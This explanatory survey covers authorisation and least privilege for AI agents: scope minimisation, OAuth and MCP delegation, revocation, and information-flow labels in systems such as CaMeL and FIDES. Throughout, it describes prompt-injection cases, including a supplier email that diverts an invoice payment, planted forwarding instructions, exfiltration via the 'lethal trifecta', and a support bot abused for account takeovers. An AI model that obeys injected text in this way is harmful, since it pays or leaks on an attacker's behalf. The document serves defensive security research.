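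Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately can grant more access than choosing scopes for the whole task. Suppose each scope has a weight, and a lower total is better. Scope A allows reading and labelling emails and has a weight of 2, while scope B allows reading, sending and drafting them and has a weight of 3. The agent plans to read and send. The narrowest scope for reading is A and the only one for sending is B, so choosing separately gives the agent both, for a total of 5. B alone covers both operations with a weight of 3 and doesn't grant the unnecessary right to label. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised through more than one route in the scope hierarchy.

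MiniScope asks the user to approve any scopes the agent does not already have. It then checks each call against the approved scopes and attaches the user's real credentials only if the call passes. If the agent later changes its plan, the solver keeps the existing scopes and adds only the scopes that grant the least extra access the new plan needs. Suppose an email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. Deleting it requires full access to Gmail, so the user sees a request for that access and can refuse.

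Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with five language models on plans for ten real services, including Gmail and Slack. The three proprietary models found the minimal set in 70–83% of cases and the two open models in 20–34%. The solver's own answers defined what counted as minimal, so the comparison does not test the solver itself. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. Zhu and colleagues also used it to examine the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails, although the product advertised read-only access.

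The calculation is exact, but the penalty it assigns to each scope is crude. A scope with a single operation that deletes a mailbox gets a smaller penalty than one with five operations that only read it. Developers can substitute another measure, but someone then has to decide how harmful each permission is. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope does not discuss whether its optimum is unique. Two sets of permissions could have the same total penalty but allow different unneeded actions, such as labelling in one and drafting in the other, and the solver's choice between them would be arbitrary.

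MiniScope would not stop an agent from paying an invoice to the wrong account. It finds the smallest set of scopes the agent's plan needs, and paying the wrong account needs the same scopes as paying the right one. Zhu and colleagues say they do not guard against a permitted call with different arguments.

### AgenTRIM: a new tool list at every step

Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, adjust the agent's tools as it works, which avoids having to predict the whole task. Before deployment, AgenTRIM tests which tools the agent really has and labels each one. By default, tools that only read are low-risk and tools that change something are high-risk. At each step the agent proposes its next calls, and a fixed rule determines which tools it may use:

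- If all the proposed calls are low-risk, the agent may use every low-risk tool.
- If all of them are high-risk, it may use only the tools it has proposed.
- If the proposal mixes the two, it may use the low-risk tools, and the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step.

This rule alone would not stop a diverted payment. If the assistant has accepted the false account number and proposes only the payment tool, the rule makes that tool available. AgenTRIM therefore has a second model approve or reject each high-risk call. This model receives the proposed call and a short summary of the task's progress, but not the agent's reasoning. The summary draws on the request, the calls made so far and their results. If a result contained the supplier's message, the summary might well record the false account number as a fact.

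Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM on the AgentDojo benchmark, using 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions containing attacks. Attacks succeeded less often against AgenTRIM than against any of the benchmark's own defences, and the agent completed more tasks with AgenTRIM than without it. Removing either the summary or the second model let more attacks succeed. With AgenTRIM, the agent took about 1.85 times as long to run and cost twice as much.

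They also report a better balance of safety and task completion than four other systems, including Progent, but the figures for those systems come from separate papers. In their comparison, Progent reduced task completion, whereas Shi and colleagues found that it did not. Differences between versions or test conditions may explain this, so the ranking is weak evidence.

### PAuth: expected calls with their values

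*PAuth* describes a form of authorisation in which submitting a task authorises only the operations needed to carry it out. Under OAuth, a user who wants to transfer 100 dollars to Bob grants the right to make transfers. Under PAuth, the same request would authorise only a transfer of 100 dollars to Bob.

For each service, PAuth derives a "slice" of the task, which is a symbolic description of the calls that service should expect. Some values are unknown at the start, so a slice can refer to the result of an earlier step. When the agent makes a call, it sends each value in an "envelope" that ties the value to its place in the slice. The service checks that the value came from the expected step.

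For the invoice, the payment server's slice could specify 4,200 euros and the account number returned by a search of the supplier register. The server would then refuse a payment to a number copied from the email, because that number would have the wrong origin. This handles unknown values better than a fixed policy, because the scope can specify a source before anybody knows what it contains. But the slice could also specify the account number in the supplier's latest email, and then the diverted payment would pass. The payment service also has to support the scheme, since it makes the check.

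### Requests that do not determine a scope

A request fully determines a scope only if it gives the action and every value that matters. "Transfer 100 dollars to Bob" does, if the user knows only one Bob. "Pay this invoice" leaves out the account. "Fix this bug", an example from Wang and colleagues, leaves out almost everything, including which files the agent may change, whether it may install software, and whether it may touch the live system. A better model would fill these gaps more accurately, but it could not recover a limit that the user never expressed.

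The hardest case is a request such as "read the file and follow its instructions". Wang and colleagues call this mis-authorisation, because the user's words give the agent permission to follow whatever the file contains. Here N(r, d) depends almost entirely on d. A scope fixed in advance either allows too little for the task to succeed or allows nearly everything in the agent's role, which lets anyone who can edit the file use those permissions.

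Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge the same limitation, using the example request "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". In their experiment, Conseca blocked the planted forwarding instruction in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails". Allowing it there was faithful to the request, but the same permission would let an attacker's urgent email direct the agent. For such requests, a scope derived from the user's words offers little protection, so the limits have to come from the agent's role or from rules the user has already set.

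### Asking first and widening later

One solution is for the agent to ask about gaps in the task before it starts. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which clarification improved success on underspecified tasks by up to 74% compared with agents that could not ask. The study did not measure security, but a user's answer can also narrow the agent's permissions. If the assistant asks Alice whether it should pay only the account in the register, her answer settles the choice between the last two rows of the invoice table. Conseca's developers can similarly have users approve a policy and the reasons given for it before work begins. However, the agent can ask only about gaps it has noticed, and it doesn't learn of the supplier's supposed change of bank until it reads the email.

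Another option is to start the agent with few permissions and add more when the task requires them. The Model Context Protocol and MiniScope both recommend this, but it interrupts the user more often. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope needed confirmation for between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. A simulated user who always chose "Always allow" soon stopped getting confirmation prompts, but by then the agent had permanent access to everything it had requested.

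Widening permissions on request also works only if the original scope was specific enough. In MiniScope, once Alice has granted the right to make payments, she isn't asked to approve a payment to a new account. If the scope names the registered account, as in the Progent example, a payment to a new account falls outside it and someone has to decide whether to allow it. Tsai and Bagdasarian's prototype would block even a genuine change of account, because they left letting users override refusals to future work.

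Permissions also need to end when the task ends. Wang and colleagues observe that "always allow" choices and session-wide permissions keep widening what an agent may do, with no principled way to narrow it again. *CreepScope* (2026), which measures permissions that remain after use, distinguishes between authorising each call correctly and maintaining least privilege throughout a task. The assistant might need the payment tool for a few seconds but keep access to it for the rest of the day. MiniScope's "Allow once" option limits a permission to the current operation, so the assistant would also have to ask again before paying the same invoice a second time.

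## Delegation: acting with someone else's rights

A task scope limits which calls an agent may make, but it does not specify whose authority those calls use. Alice's assistant has no rights of its own at the bank, so it pays the invoice using a right that the firm gave Alice and she lent to it. Delegation means passing some of one's rights to an agent, which may pass part of them on to other agents.

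### Whose name goes on the payment

Alice's firm could connect the assistant to the payment server in three ways. The assistant could sign in as Alice, using her password or a session she has opened. It could use a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person and has its own rights. Or it could identify itself as the assistant and show that it is acting for Alice.

| | Signs in as Alice | Uses a service account | Acts for Alice under its own name |
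|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on its actions | Everything Alice may do | Everything the account may do, whoever asks | Only what both Alice and the assistant may do |
| Entry in the payment log | "Alice paid" | "The assistant paid" | "The assistant paid for Alice" |
| How to stop it | End Alice's sessions or change her password | Disable the account, which stops the assistant for everyone | Withdraw its authority to act for Alice |

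Letting an agent sign in as the user takes the least work, and agents that run on the user's own computer often do this by default. In August 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, warned against carrying such outdated practices over to agents. According to @IT's Japanese article on the warning, *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST objects that shared credentials obscure who performed an action, which causes legal trouble with financial transactions and medical records. NIST also considers a person's full rights too broad for an agent, because an agent can use many tools and data sets in a short time and may delete something nobody expected it to touch.

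When the assistant uses a service account, the log names the assistant but not Alice. Everyone who can talk to the assistant, including Bob from marketing, also gets the account's rights unless other software checks who is asking.

Recording both parties avoids these problems, but every service that handles the request must then support requests that name two parties. An investigation may need more than those two names. Surapani and colleagues want an agent's identity record to include the specific running copy of the agent, its operator, the person who authorised it, its tools, and the delegation's scope and validity period.

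### Access tokens and what they leave out

OAuth, the standard that MiniScope builds on, involves four parties. Alice is the resource owner. The client is the software in the host that makes calls for her. The resource server holds the resource the client uses, in this case the payment tool. The authorisation server prompts Alice for consent and issues an access token, which the client attaches to each call.

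An access token has an expiry time, one or more scopes and an audience, which is the server that should accept it. The authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which lets the client get new access tokens after the old one expires, without asking Alice again.

Most access tokens work for whoever holds them. An extension called DPoP ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. This does not help when the assistant itself misuses the token, because the assistant has the key. Surapani and colleagues write that possession of a key does not prove that the model chose a tool for an authorised purpose.

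Scopes do not help either, because one called `payments:write` would cover a payment to the thief as well as one to the supplier.

### One authorised call under MCP

The latest version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) listed on its blog is 2026-07-28. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) applies OAuth to servers that clients reach over HTTP, though support is optional. A server that runs on the user's computer and exchanges text directly with the client gets its credentials from its environment instead, which often means whatever keys the user has stored there.

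Suppose the payment server supports authorisation and the assistant has never used it before. The call then goes as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it, tells the client where to find its authorisation details and normally names the scope it needs, here `payments:write`.
2. The client looks up the authorisation server, obtains an identifier for itself and records which authorisation server it is about to use.
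3. The client opens Alice's browser at the authorisation server. Its request names the scope and the payment server.
4. Alice signs in and agrees. The authorisation server sends the client a code, usually together with its own name. If the name differs from the one on record, the client stops.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token, naming the payment server again and proving that it started the request.
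6. The client repeats its original request with the token attached. The payment server checks that the token is valid, has not expired, was meant for this server and has the right scope. It then sends the order to the bank.

The comparison of names in step 4 is new in this version and guards against what Model Context Protocol (2026) calls a "mix-up", in which a client confuses one authorisation server with another. The protection is incomplete because a server that has never announced support for the check may omit its name, and the client then proceeds anyway. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes six such refinements and notes that all of them apply established OAuth practice rather than new concepts.

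None of these steps checks the account number. But the server can vary the scope it requires with the call's arguments, so the firm could require a separate scope for payments above 5,000 euros. If the client's token lacks that scope, the server refuses the call and identifies the missing scope, and the client requests a new token.

The new request should include all the scopes the client asked for before, so that the client keeps the permissions it still needs. This is convenient for long tasks, as Tabata explains, but it means a client's authority tends to grow as it works.

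Alice may never see the consent screen in step 4. An MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization lets an organisation grant access centrally, so that its staff find their servers connected when they first log in. The firm then decides for her, probably long before the invoice arrives.

### From the payment server to the bank

The payment server now has to call the bank, but it cannot forward the assistant's token because MCP forbids servers to accept or pass along tokens meant for other services. If services did not check a token's audience (the service it was issued for), any server that received Alice's token could present it elsewhere and act for her there.

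The payment server could use the firm's own bank key, but then its request to the bank would not name Alice. With token exchange, an OAuth extension, the payment server instead presents the token it received to an authorisation server and gets a new one with the bank as its audience. The new token can name Alice as the user and the payment server as the party acting for her. This works only if the bank trusts the issuer and can read both names.

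Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a client ask for one particular transaction instead of a broad scope. For the invoice, the request could contain these fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay a supplier |
| Amount | 4,200 euros |
| Account | The number in the supplier register |
| Invoice | Its number |

The authorisation server can show these details to Alice and tie the token to them, and the payment server can refuse any call that doesn't match them. But if the assistant fills in the fields after reading the email, the request will contain the new account number. To catch the change, Alice would have to notice it on the consent screen, or the authorisation server would have to compare the number with the register.

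According to Surapani and colleagues, the remaining difficulty is connecting a task in ordinary language, the agent's chain of decisions, and the final action, which no token format does by itself.

### Rights that only shrink

The assistant may hand the payment to a sub-agent, a second agent that it starts for part of the task. Attenuation means narrowing authority as it passes from one party to the next. Surapani and colleagues number their five layers of principals in order of authority, from 0 (the human user) to 4 (the tool). The number of steps in a real delegation varies, because it can skip a layer, branch into several sub-agents and merge again.

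Let Rᵢ be the set of calls that layer i permits. The effective right at the end of the chain is the set of calls that every layer permits:

E = R₀ ∩ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ R₃ ∩ R₄.

Suppose Alice may pay suppliers up to 10,000 euros at a time, but the firm allows only 5,000 through the assistant.

| Layer | What it permits | Effective right so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Alice | Payments up to 10,000 euros | Up to 10,000 euros |
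| 1. The firm, as operator | Payments up to 5,000 euros through the assistant | Up to 5,000 euros |
| 2. The assistant, as main agent | Payments up to 5,000 euros | Up to 5,000 euros |
| 3. The payment sub-agent | One payment of 4,200 euros to the registered account | That one payment |
| 4. The payment server | Any payment the firm's bank key allows | That one payment |

If the assistant mistakenly grants the sub-agent 8,000 euros, the sub-agent still cannot pay more than 5,000. If the firm cuts Alice's own limit to 3,000 euros while the sub-agent is working, the effective right becomes empty. Taking the lowest limit would suggest that the sub-agent may still pay 3,000, but it has permission for one payment of exactly 4,200, which Alice may no longer make. (The formula covers each payment separately and does not limit their total.)

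The last row holds only if the payment server checks the earlier rows. Its bank key allows payments far above 4,200 euros, so the bank will not block a larger one.

Surapani and colleagues give an example of how a delegation chain fails without attenuation. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which only requires reading. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit, and the sub-agent has a valid credential for payments. The payment service recognises the caller and pays. The user never delegated the right to pay anyone, but the payment went through because each credential was valid.

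The credential itself has to contain the limit, because an instruction to the sub-agent would not enforce it. Macaroons, a type of token designed for this, let a holder add restrictions that the next holder cannot remove. The assistant could restrict its own token by adding the recipient, the amount and a deadline, then pass it to the sub-agent without contacting the authorisation server again. However, the payment server must be able to interpret every restriction, and few servers are built for this today. Surapani and colleagues describe the agreement on such designs as an intuition shared by a few early sources.

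### Expiry and revocation

A delegated right should end no later than the right it came from. Suppose the assistant's token expires at 15:00 and the sub-agent's at 14:20, and Alice cancels the payment at 14:05. Cancelling has to reach all of the following:

- the assistant's access token, and its refresh token, which could otherwise produce a new one
- the sub-agent's token
- any token the payment server has obtained for the bank by exchange
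- the running sub-agent and any payment order still waiting in a queue

Many servers verify a signed token without contacting the issuer. Such a server would keep accepting the sub-agent's token for another fifteen minutes. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this period. Checking every call with the issuer nearly eliminates it, but adds delay and stops all payments whenever the issuer is unavailable. None of these measures can undo a payment the bank has already made.

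To enforce the limit of one payment, the payment server must record that it has used the permission. The token's signature stays valid however often someone presents it, so without that record someone could use a copy of the token to pay the supplier twice.

A token that expires at a set time can remain valid after its task ends or expire before the task is finished. Surapani and colleagues therefore want events to trigger revocation as well, including the end of the task, a change of model or instructions, a leaked credential and a detected injection. They also distinguish suspending an agent from retiring it. Both keep the agent's record, so investigators can still trace what it did.

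Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) covers new US guidance on the lifetimes, verification and revocation of tokens. It describes an attack in which foreign actors used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. Revoking individual tokens does little to stop an attacker who can sign new ones, so servers have to stop trusting the key itself. According to the guidance, cloud providers and their customers have to coordinate to revoke access, which slows revocation in practice.

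### One agent, many users

The firm's assistant serves Alice, Bob and perhaps a hundred others. A service account that can handle all their requests needs their combined rights, which is far too much for any single request. The remedy is to compute the effective rights afresh for each request, keeping only those that both the assistant and the person asking hold. That person's identity must come from a login that the host has checked rather than from the conversation, where Bob could claim to be Alice.

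*AI Agents Security*, a post on a developer's blog, recommends that developers treat even an agent they built themselves as an outsider, with the same access as the user it represents. A shop's agent would then see the current customer's invoices and the public catalogue, but nothing about other customers.

The rule is harder to apply when Alice and Bob share a conversation with the assistant. If the assistant may use only the rights they have in common, Alice cannot pay an invoice while Bob is present. If it uses the rights of whoever spoke last, Alice can pay, but Bob can read the results, and he can also get the same information later from stored memories. When a payment run is scheduled overnight, no user is present. The firm can give the assistant its own rights for that job, as MCP allows, but someone must still be accountable for them.

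Account recovery is even harder because the person asking can no longer log in. There is no verified user whose rights could limit the agent, and the agent's job is to help restore access to an account that may belong to someone else.

In spring 2026, attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 1 June that the accounts of the Obama White House and of a senior figure in the US Space Force had briefly displayed pro-Iranian images. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach to 17 April, 44 days before Meta discovered it. The true number may be lower because, according to SecurityWeek, Meta's count may include some owners who had recovered their own accounts.

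Accounts of the cause differ. Ian Goldin, a security researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compared support bots to human staff whom a caller can talk into granting access. Meta later told the authorities in Maine that the tool had "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in separate code, which failed to verify that the requester was connected to the account. Meta has an interest in presenting the fault as an ordinary bug, but its explanation is specific and comes from a legal filing. If the explanation is correct, a model that was harder to persuade might have made little difference.

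In either version of events, the support system was a confused deputy. It could change access to many accounts, and no working check stopped it from doing so for a requester who had no right to the account. A separate check on the account did help, since the attackers said they could not take over accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Meta disabled the tool and reset the affected passwords.

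### Standards for agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began its work on agents with a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NCCoE asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how organisations should issue and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 responses.

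In October 2026, Booth and colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Every agent should have an identity separate from those of the people it works for, and investigators should be able to trace it to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions (summarised in Biometric Update, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*). NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles, and it plans demonstrations and a practical guide.

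The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, is working on several of the missing parts. One draft, described by Surapani and colleagues, treats an agent as a workload (a running program with its own identity) and requires systems to preserve the user's context for authorisation and audit. According to @IT, NIST's August post also points to Transaction Tokens, which carry authorisation details along a chain of calls. These proposals build on existing standards. Most respondents to NIST favoured that approach over starting afresh, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

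The same article reports that the industry has not yet worked out what evidence of delegation a service should require, or when. A valid credential from Alice doesn't show whether she wanted her agent to make a particular payment. Surapani and colleagues add that there is no widely adopted vocabulary for describing an approved task in a form servers can enforce. For consumers, even telling a person from an agent is still an open problem.

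Delegation is least settled when it crosses company boundaries. The firm, the payment provider and the bank may each run their own systems. Each company can verify only the part it sees (Fortune, 2026). If Alice withdraws her authority, nothing yet determines how quickly the bank must learn of it, or who bears the loss if it learns too late. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent. It would also generally require agents authorised to act for users to keep real-time records of their actions.

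## Tracking where the data in a tool call came from

Alice's payment can go to a thief even when every permission behind it is correct, if the account number came from the thief's email. The firm can catch this by checking the number against its supplier register, which lists the correct account numbers. Most other tool-call arguments, such as the recipient of a summary or the time of a meeting, have no such list to check against.

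*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. Here the missing information is the account number's provenance, the record of where the number came from and what influenced it.

Information flow control uses that record. It labels data by source or secrecy and restricts where labelled data may go. Dorothy Denning published the mathematical model behind it in 1976, for conventional programs.

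### Labels and how they combine

An integrity label records whether an outsider could have written or altered a piece of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two values, T for trusted and U for untrusted. A secrecy label records who may read the data, and its simplest values are L for public and H for secret. The permitted directions of flow are

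T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H,

where ⊑ means "may flow to". Trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but not the reverse. Public data may likewise go wherever secret data may go.

If a program computes z from x and y, the label of z is the join of their labels:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y).

The join keeps the more restrictive value, so T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H. A summary that draws on both Alice's request and the supplier's email is therefore untrusted, even if most of it came from Alice.

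Secrecy labels can also name the permitted readers. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol may read a contract, while Bob, Carol and Dan may read a price list. Only Bob and Carol may read a document that combines the two.

Nobody can reliably trace which words in a language model's context shaped its output, so the safe default is to give everything the model produces the join of all the labels in its context.

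### The rule applied to the payment

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, state the test for a tool call. Let ℓ₀ be the label of the context in which the model decided to make the call, and let ℓ₁ to ℓₙ be the labels of its arguments. The policy sets a limit π for each of these. The call may run only if

ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every i from 0 to n.

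For the payment tool, the firm would set every limit to T:

| Part of the call | Source | Label | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | Alice's request | T | T | Pass |
| Amount | Alice's request | T | T | Pass |
| Account number | Supplier's email | U | T | Fail |

The software stops the call because untrusted data may not be used where trusted data is required. If the account number comes from the register instead, all three parts pass. The software would stop the original call even if the change of bank were genuine, because the label records only where the data came from.

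Secrecy needs a second test: a call may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. If the assistant quotes an internal memo in the payment reference, the call fails because the supplier is not allowed to read the memo. Costa and colleagues note that this test does not prevent prompt injection but limits the damage, since an injected instruction might cause an email, but not one that shows secrets to someone who is not allowed to read them.

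The payment table leaves out a problem with ordinary agents, which read the email and decide to pay in the same context. Once an agent has read the email, its whole context is untrusted, and so is every decision it makes there. Even a payment to the registered account would therefore fail. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model.

### CaMeL: a plan written before the data arrives

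Google DeepMind's CaMeL divides the work between two models, a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes the plan, and the quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how an interpreter, a program that runs other programs line by line, connects them. Alice's invoice would go through these steps:

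1. The privileged model writes a short program in restricted Python. It searches the mailbox, asks the quarantined model for the account number and calls the payment tool.
2. The interpreter runs the search and stores the emails in a variable, which the privileged model never sees.
3. The quarantined model extracts an account number in a fixed format. The interpreter stores it with tags that record its sources and permitted readers.
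4. Before the payment, a policy function checks the call and the tags, then allows or refuses it and gives a reason.

(CaMeL's developers call these tags "capabilities", but unlike Hardy's capabilities they describe a value and do not grant a right.)

Even when a plan is fixed in advance, injected text can change the values it uses. In this example, it could change the account number that step 3 returns, so the payment also needs the policy check in step 4. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the similar example of an altered recipient address.

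Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before any tool runs. Their software translates the program into a finite set of states and searches every possible path for a violation. One of their rules forbids any path on which the recipient or amount of a transfer depends on untrusted data. This rule would reject the plan above before the assistant opened the mailbox. The software then describes the failing path to the privileged model, which could write a new plan that uses the register. Because the translation simplifies loops, the check can reject safe plans.

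Planning in advance suits short tasks with well-defined tools. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a plan has to allow for whatever might appear. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on the AgentDojo benchmark.

If one agent writes the account number into an ordinary sentence for a sub-agent, the number loses its label. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an extended interpreter that passes such values separately, with their provenance attached, so that each agent can enforce the same policy.

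### FIDES: labels inside the agent's loop

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which a model chooses each step after seeing the last result. Its planner labels each field of a result. If a field's label is more restrictive than that of the current context, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For example, the model might see an email's date but not its text.

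The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model extract something from it. It can also read the variable itself, but then its context takes on the variable's label, which limits what the model may do next.

FIDES can also restrict the form of the isolated model's answer. Alice's assistant could ask whether any email mentions a new bank account and accept only yes or no. The answer comes from untrusted text, but a yes or no cannot carry an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it. If the answer is yes, the assistant can refer the invoice to the finance department without the planner reading the email. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, object that such exceptions are hard to audit, because a reviewer looking at one run cannot tell an intended exception from a leak.

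What FIDES can do securely depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of calls completes it whatever the data contains. Sending Alice's manager a summary of three emails is data-independent, because the isolated model can write the summary and the planner can pass it on unread. Checking the emails for a meeting request and creating an event only if there is one is data-dependent, because the planner needs information from the emails to decide whether to create the event.

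### Asking the user only when the labels require it

When a check fails, the agent can ask a person instead of ending the task. RTBAS and PRUDENTIA use labels to decide when the agent should ask.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *RTBAS* that each step usually depends on only part of the conversation. Before a step, a screener selects the relevant parts. The screener is either a second language model or a small network that estimates how strongly the output depends on each part. The software joins the labels of the selected parts and hides everything whose label is more restrictive than the joined label. The model then proposes a call, and the software prompts the user only if the joined label breaks the policy.

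If the screener selects Alice's request and the register entry but not the email, the assistant can pay without asking her. If it selects the email, Alice has to confirm the payment. A bad choice by the screener does not weaken security, because the model does not receive the parts left out, but it can cause an unnecessary prompt or leave the model without information it needs.

PRUDENTIA, by Kolluri and colleagues, builds on FIDES. It tells the planning model which labels and policies apply, so the model can look for a way to do the task that needs no approval. Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the data, which changes the data's label from untrusted to trusted. For example, if an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

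Endorsement would be risky for the invoice. If Alice endorsed the supplier's email because it looked familiar, the new account number would become trusted and the payment would run without further approval. PRUDENTIA has no equivalent of endorsement for secrecy, because whether to disclose something depends on the situation, and approving individual calls reflects that better. The same argument seems to apply to account numbers.

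### Results on AgentDojo

The table's figures for CaMeL come from a test in *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper by the developers of a competing system, who adapted CaMeL's released code to the benchmark. The other figures come from each system's own developers. The models and test conditions differed, so the rows are not a ranking.

| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Conditions |
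|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 30% | Adapted code |
| FIDES | 0 | 50% | GPT-4o; average of four task groups |
| PRUDENTIA | 0, by assumption | 59% | o3-mini; no human approvals |
| RTBAS | 0 that broke its policy | 7% or 10% below an undefended agent, depending on the screener | GPT-4o; software skipped calls that needed approval |

CaMeL's low completion rate, compared with 61% for both SecureClaw and Progent in the same test, may partly reflect the adaptation. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, by contrast, describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. But Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its completion rate on the banking tasks. They too built a rival system, but similar results from two separate tests make it likely that CaMeL substantially reduces task completion.

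In tests of FIDES, an unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks on average. Adding label checks reduced this to 42%, and hiding untrusted text in variables brought it back up to 50%. Many of the tasks FIDES failed were banking tasks that told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy blocks on purpose. With its policy checks switched off, FIDES still allowed 21 attacks, compared with 152 for the unprotected agent, so hiding the text was not enough for security.

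Despite its zero, FIDES might have missed the diverted invoice, because the tested policies checked whether the decision to call a tool came from a trusted context but not where the arguments came from. An account number taken from an email and passed along in a variable would have satisfied those policies. The stricter limits in the payment table would stop it, but they would probably also block more tasks. Costa and colleagues also marked the fields that the benchmark's attacks target as untrusted, whereas a firm would have to guess where attacks might appear.

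Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons overstate the cost of labels, because in practice many unprotected agents ask a person before every consequential action. They measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals per task:

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (number of tasks).

Earlier studies had compared labelled agents at k = 0 with unprotected agents that in effect had unlimited approvals. With o3-mini at k = 0, PRUDENTIA completed 59% of tasks, FIDES completed 50%, and an ordinary agent that had to ask before consequential actions completed 24%. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, FIDES completed slightly more tasks than PRUDENTIA (76% against 73%), but it needed about 37 approvals across all the tasks it completed, while PRUDENTIA needed about 19.

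The argument is convincing for a firm that would otherwise require approval for every payment or email, but weaker where an agent would have run without approval. PRUDENTIA's result of zero also depends on the test's assumption that people would reject every call that came from an attack. On a second benchmark, WASP, attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15–61% of cases and never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. Those tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the planner never needed to read untrusted text.

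RTBAS did worst on tasks in the messaging service Slack, many of which involve acting on content from untrusted websites. It completed 22% or 33% of the Slack tasks, depending on the screener, though those figures would have been higher if a user had approved some of the skipped calls. It also roughly doubled the running time and cost. In a separate test of 37 tasks involving private data, it asked for unnecessary confirmation in 8% or 16% of cases, compared with 30% for a system that asked before every call.

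### A coarser rule without labels

A simpler rule is never to give one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can read an instruction in a stranger's email, find a secret in the user's files and send it to the stranger. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack without requiring anyone to label data or track it through a program.

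However, many ordinary tasks need all three. An agent that summarises Alice's recent emails and sends the summary to her manager reads private mail, some of it from strangers, and then sends a message. Labels could allow this while blocking the same summary from going to an outsider, but the coarse rule forbids both.

Alice's firm could split the invoice work between two agents. One would read mail and report only to Alice, and the other would pay registered suppliers and never see mail. Alice would then have to carry information between them. If the firm connected the agents directly to save her that work, text from the mail agent could influence the payment agent, so the contents of an email could again affect payments.

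The rule also addresses leaks more than fraudulent payments. An agent that can read a stranger's email and make payments might send 4,200 euros to a thief even if it has no access to secrets.

### Where labels stop helping

Labels tend to spread until an agent can do very little, which researchers call label creep. One untrusted email makes a summary untrusted, a report that uses the summary becomes untrusted too, and soon every useful action needs approval. Hiding or screening untrusted text slows the spread, but a task that depends on outside data still needs an exception or a person's approval.

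Somebody also has to assign the labels, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that this burden will probably fall on developers. In one of their tests, the user's text contained an injected instruction, but the system had labelled that text as trusted and did not track it. Authenticating the sender's address does not make an email safe to trust, because the check also succeeds when a thief has broken into the supplier's mailbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies trust in the user's initial request as another gap. If Alice pastes the email into her request, the system labels the thief's account number as trusted.

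Tools have to preserve labels as well. If one tool writes an untrusted account number to the supplier register and another reads it back as trusted, the check is useless. The same can happen when an agent saves the number in shared memory without its source.

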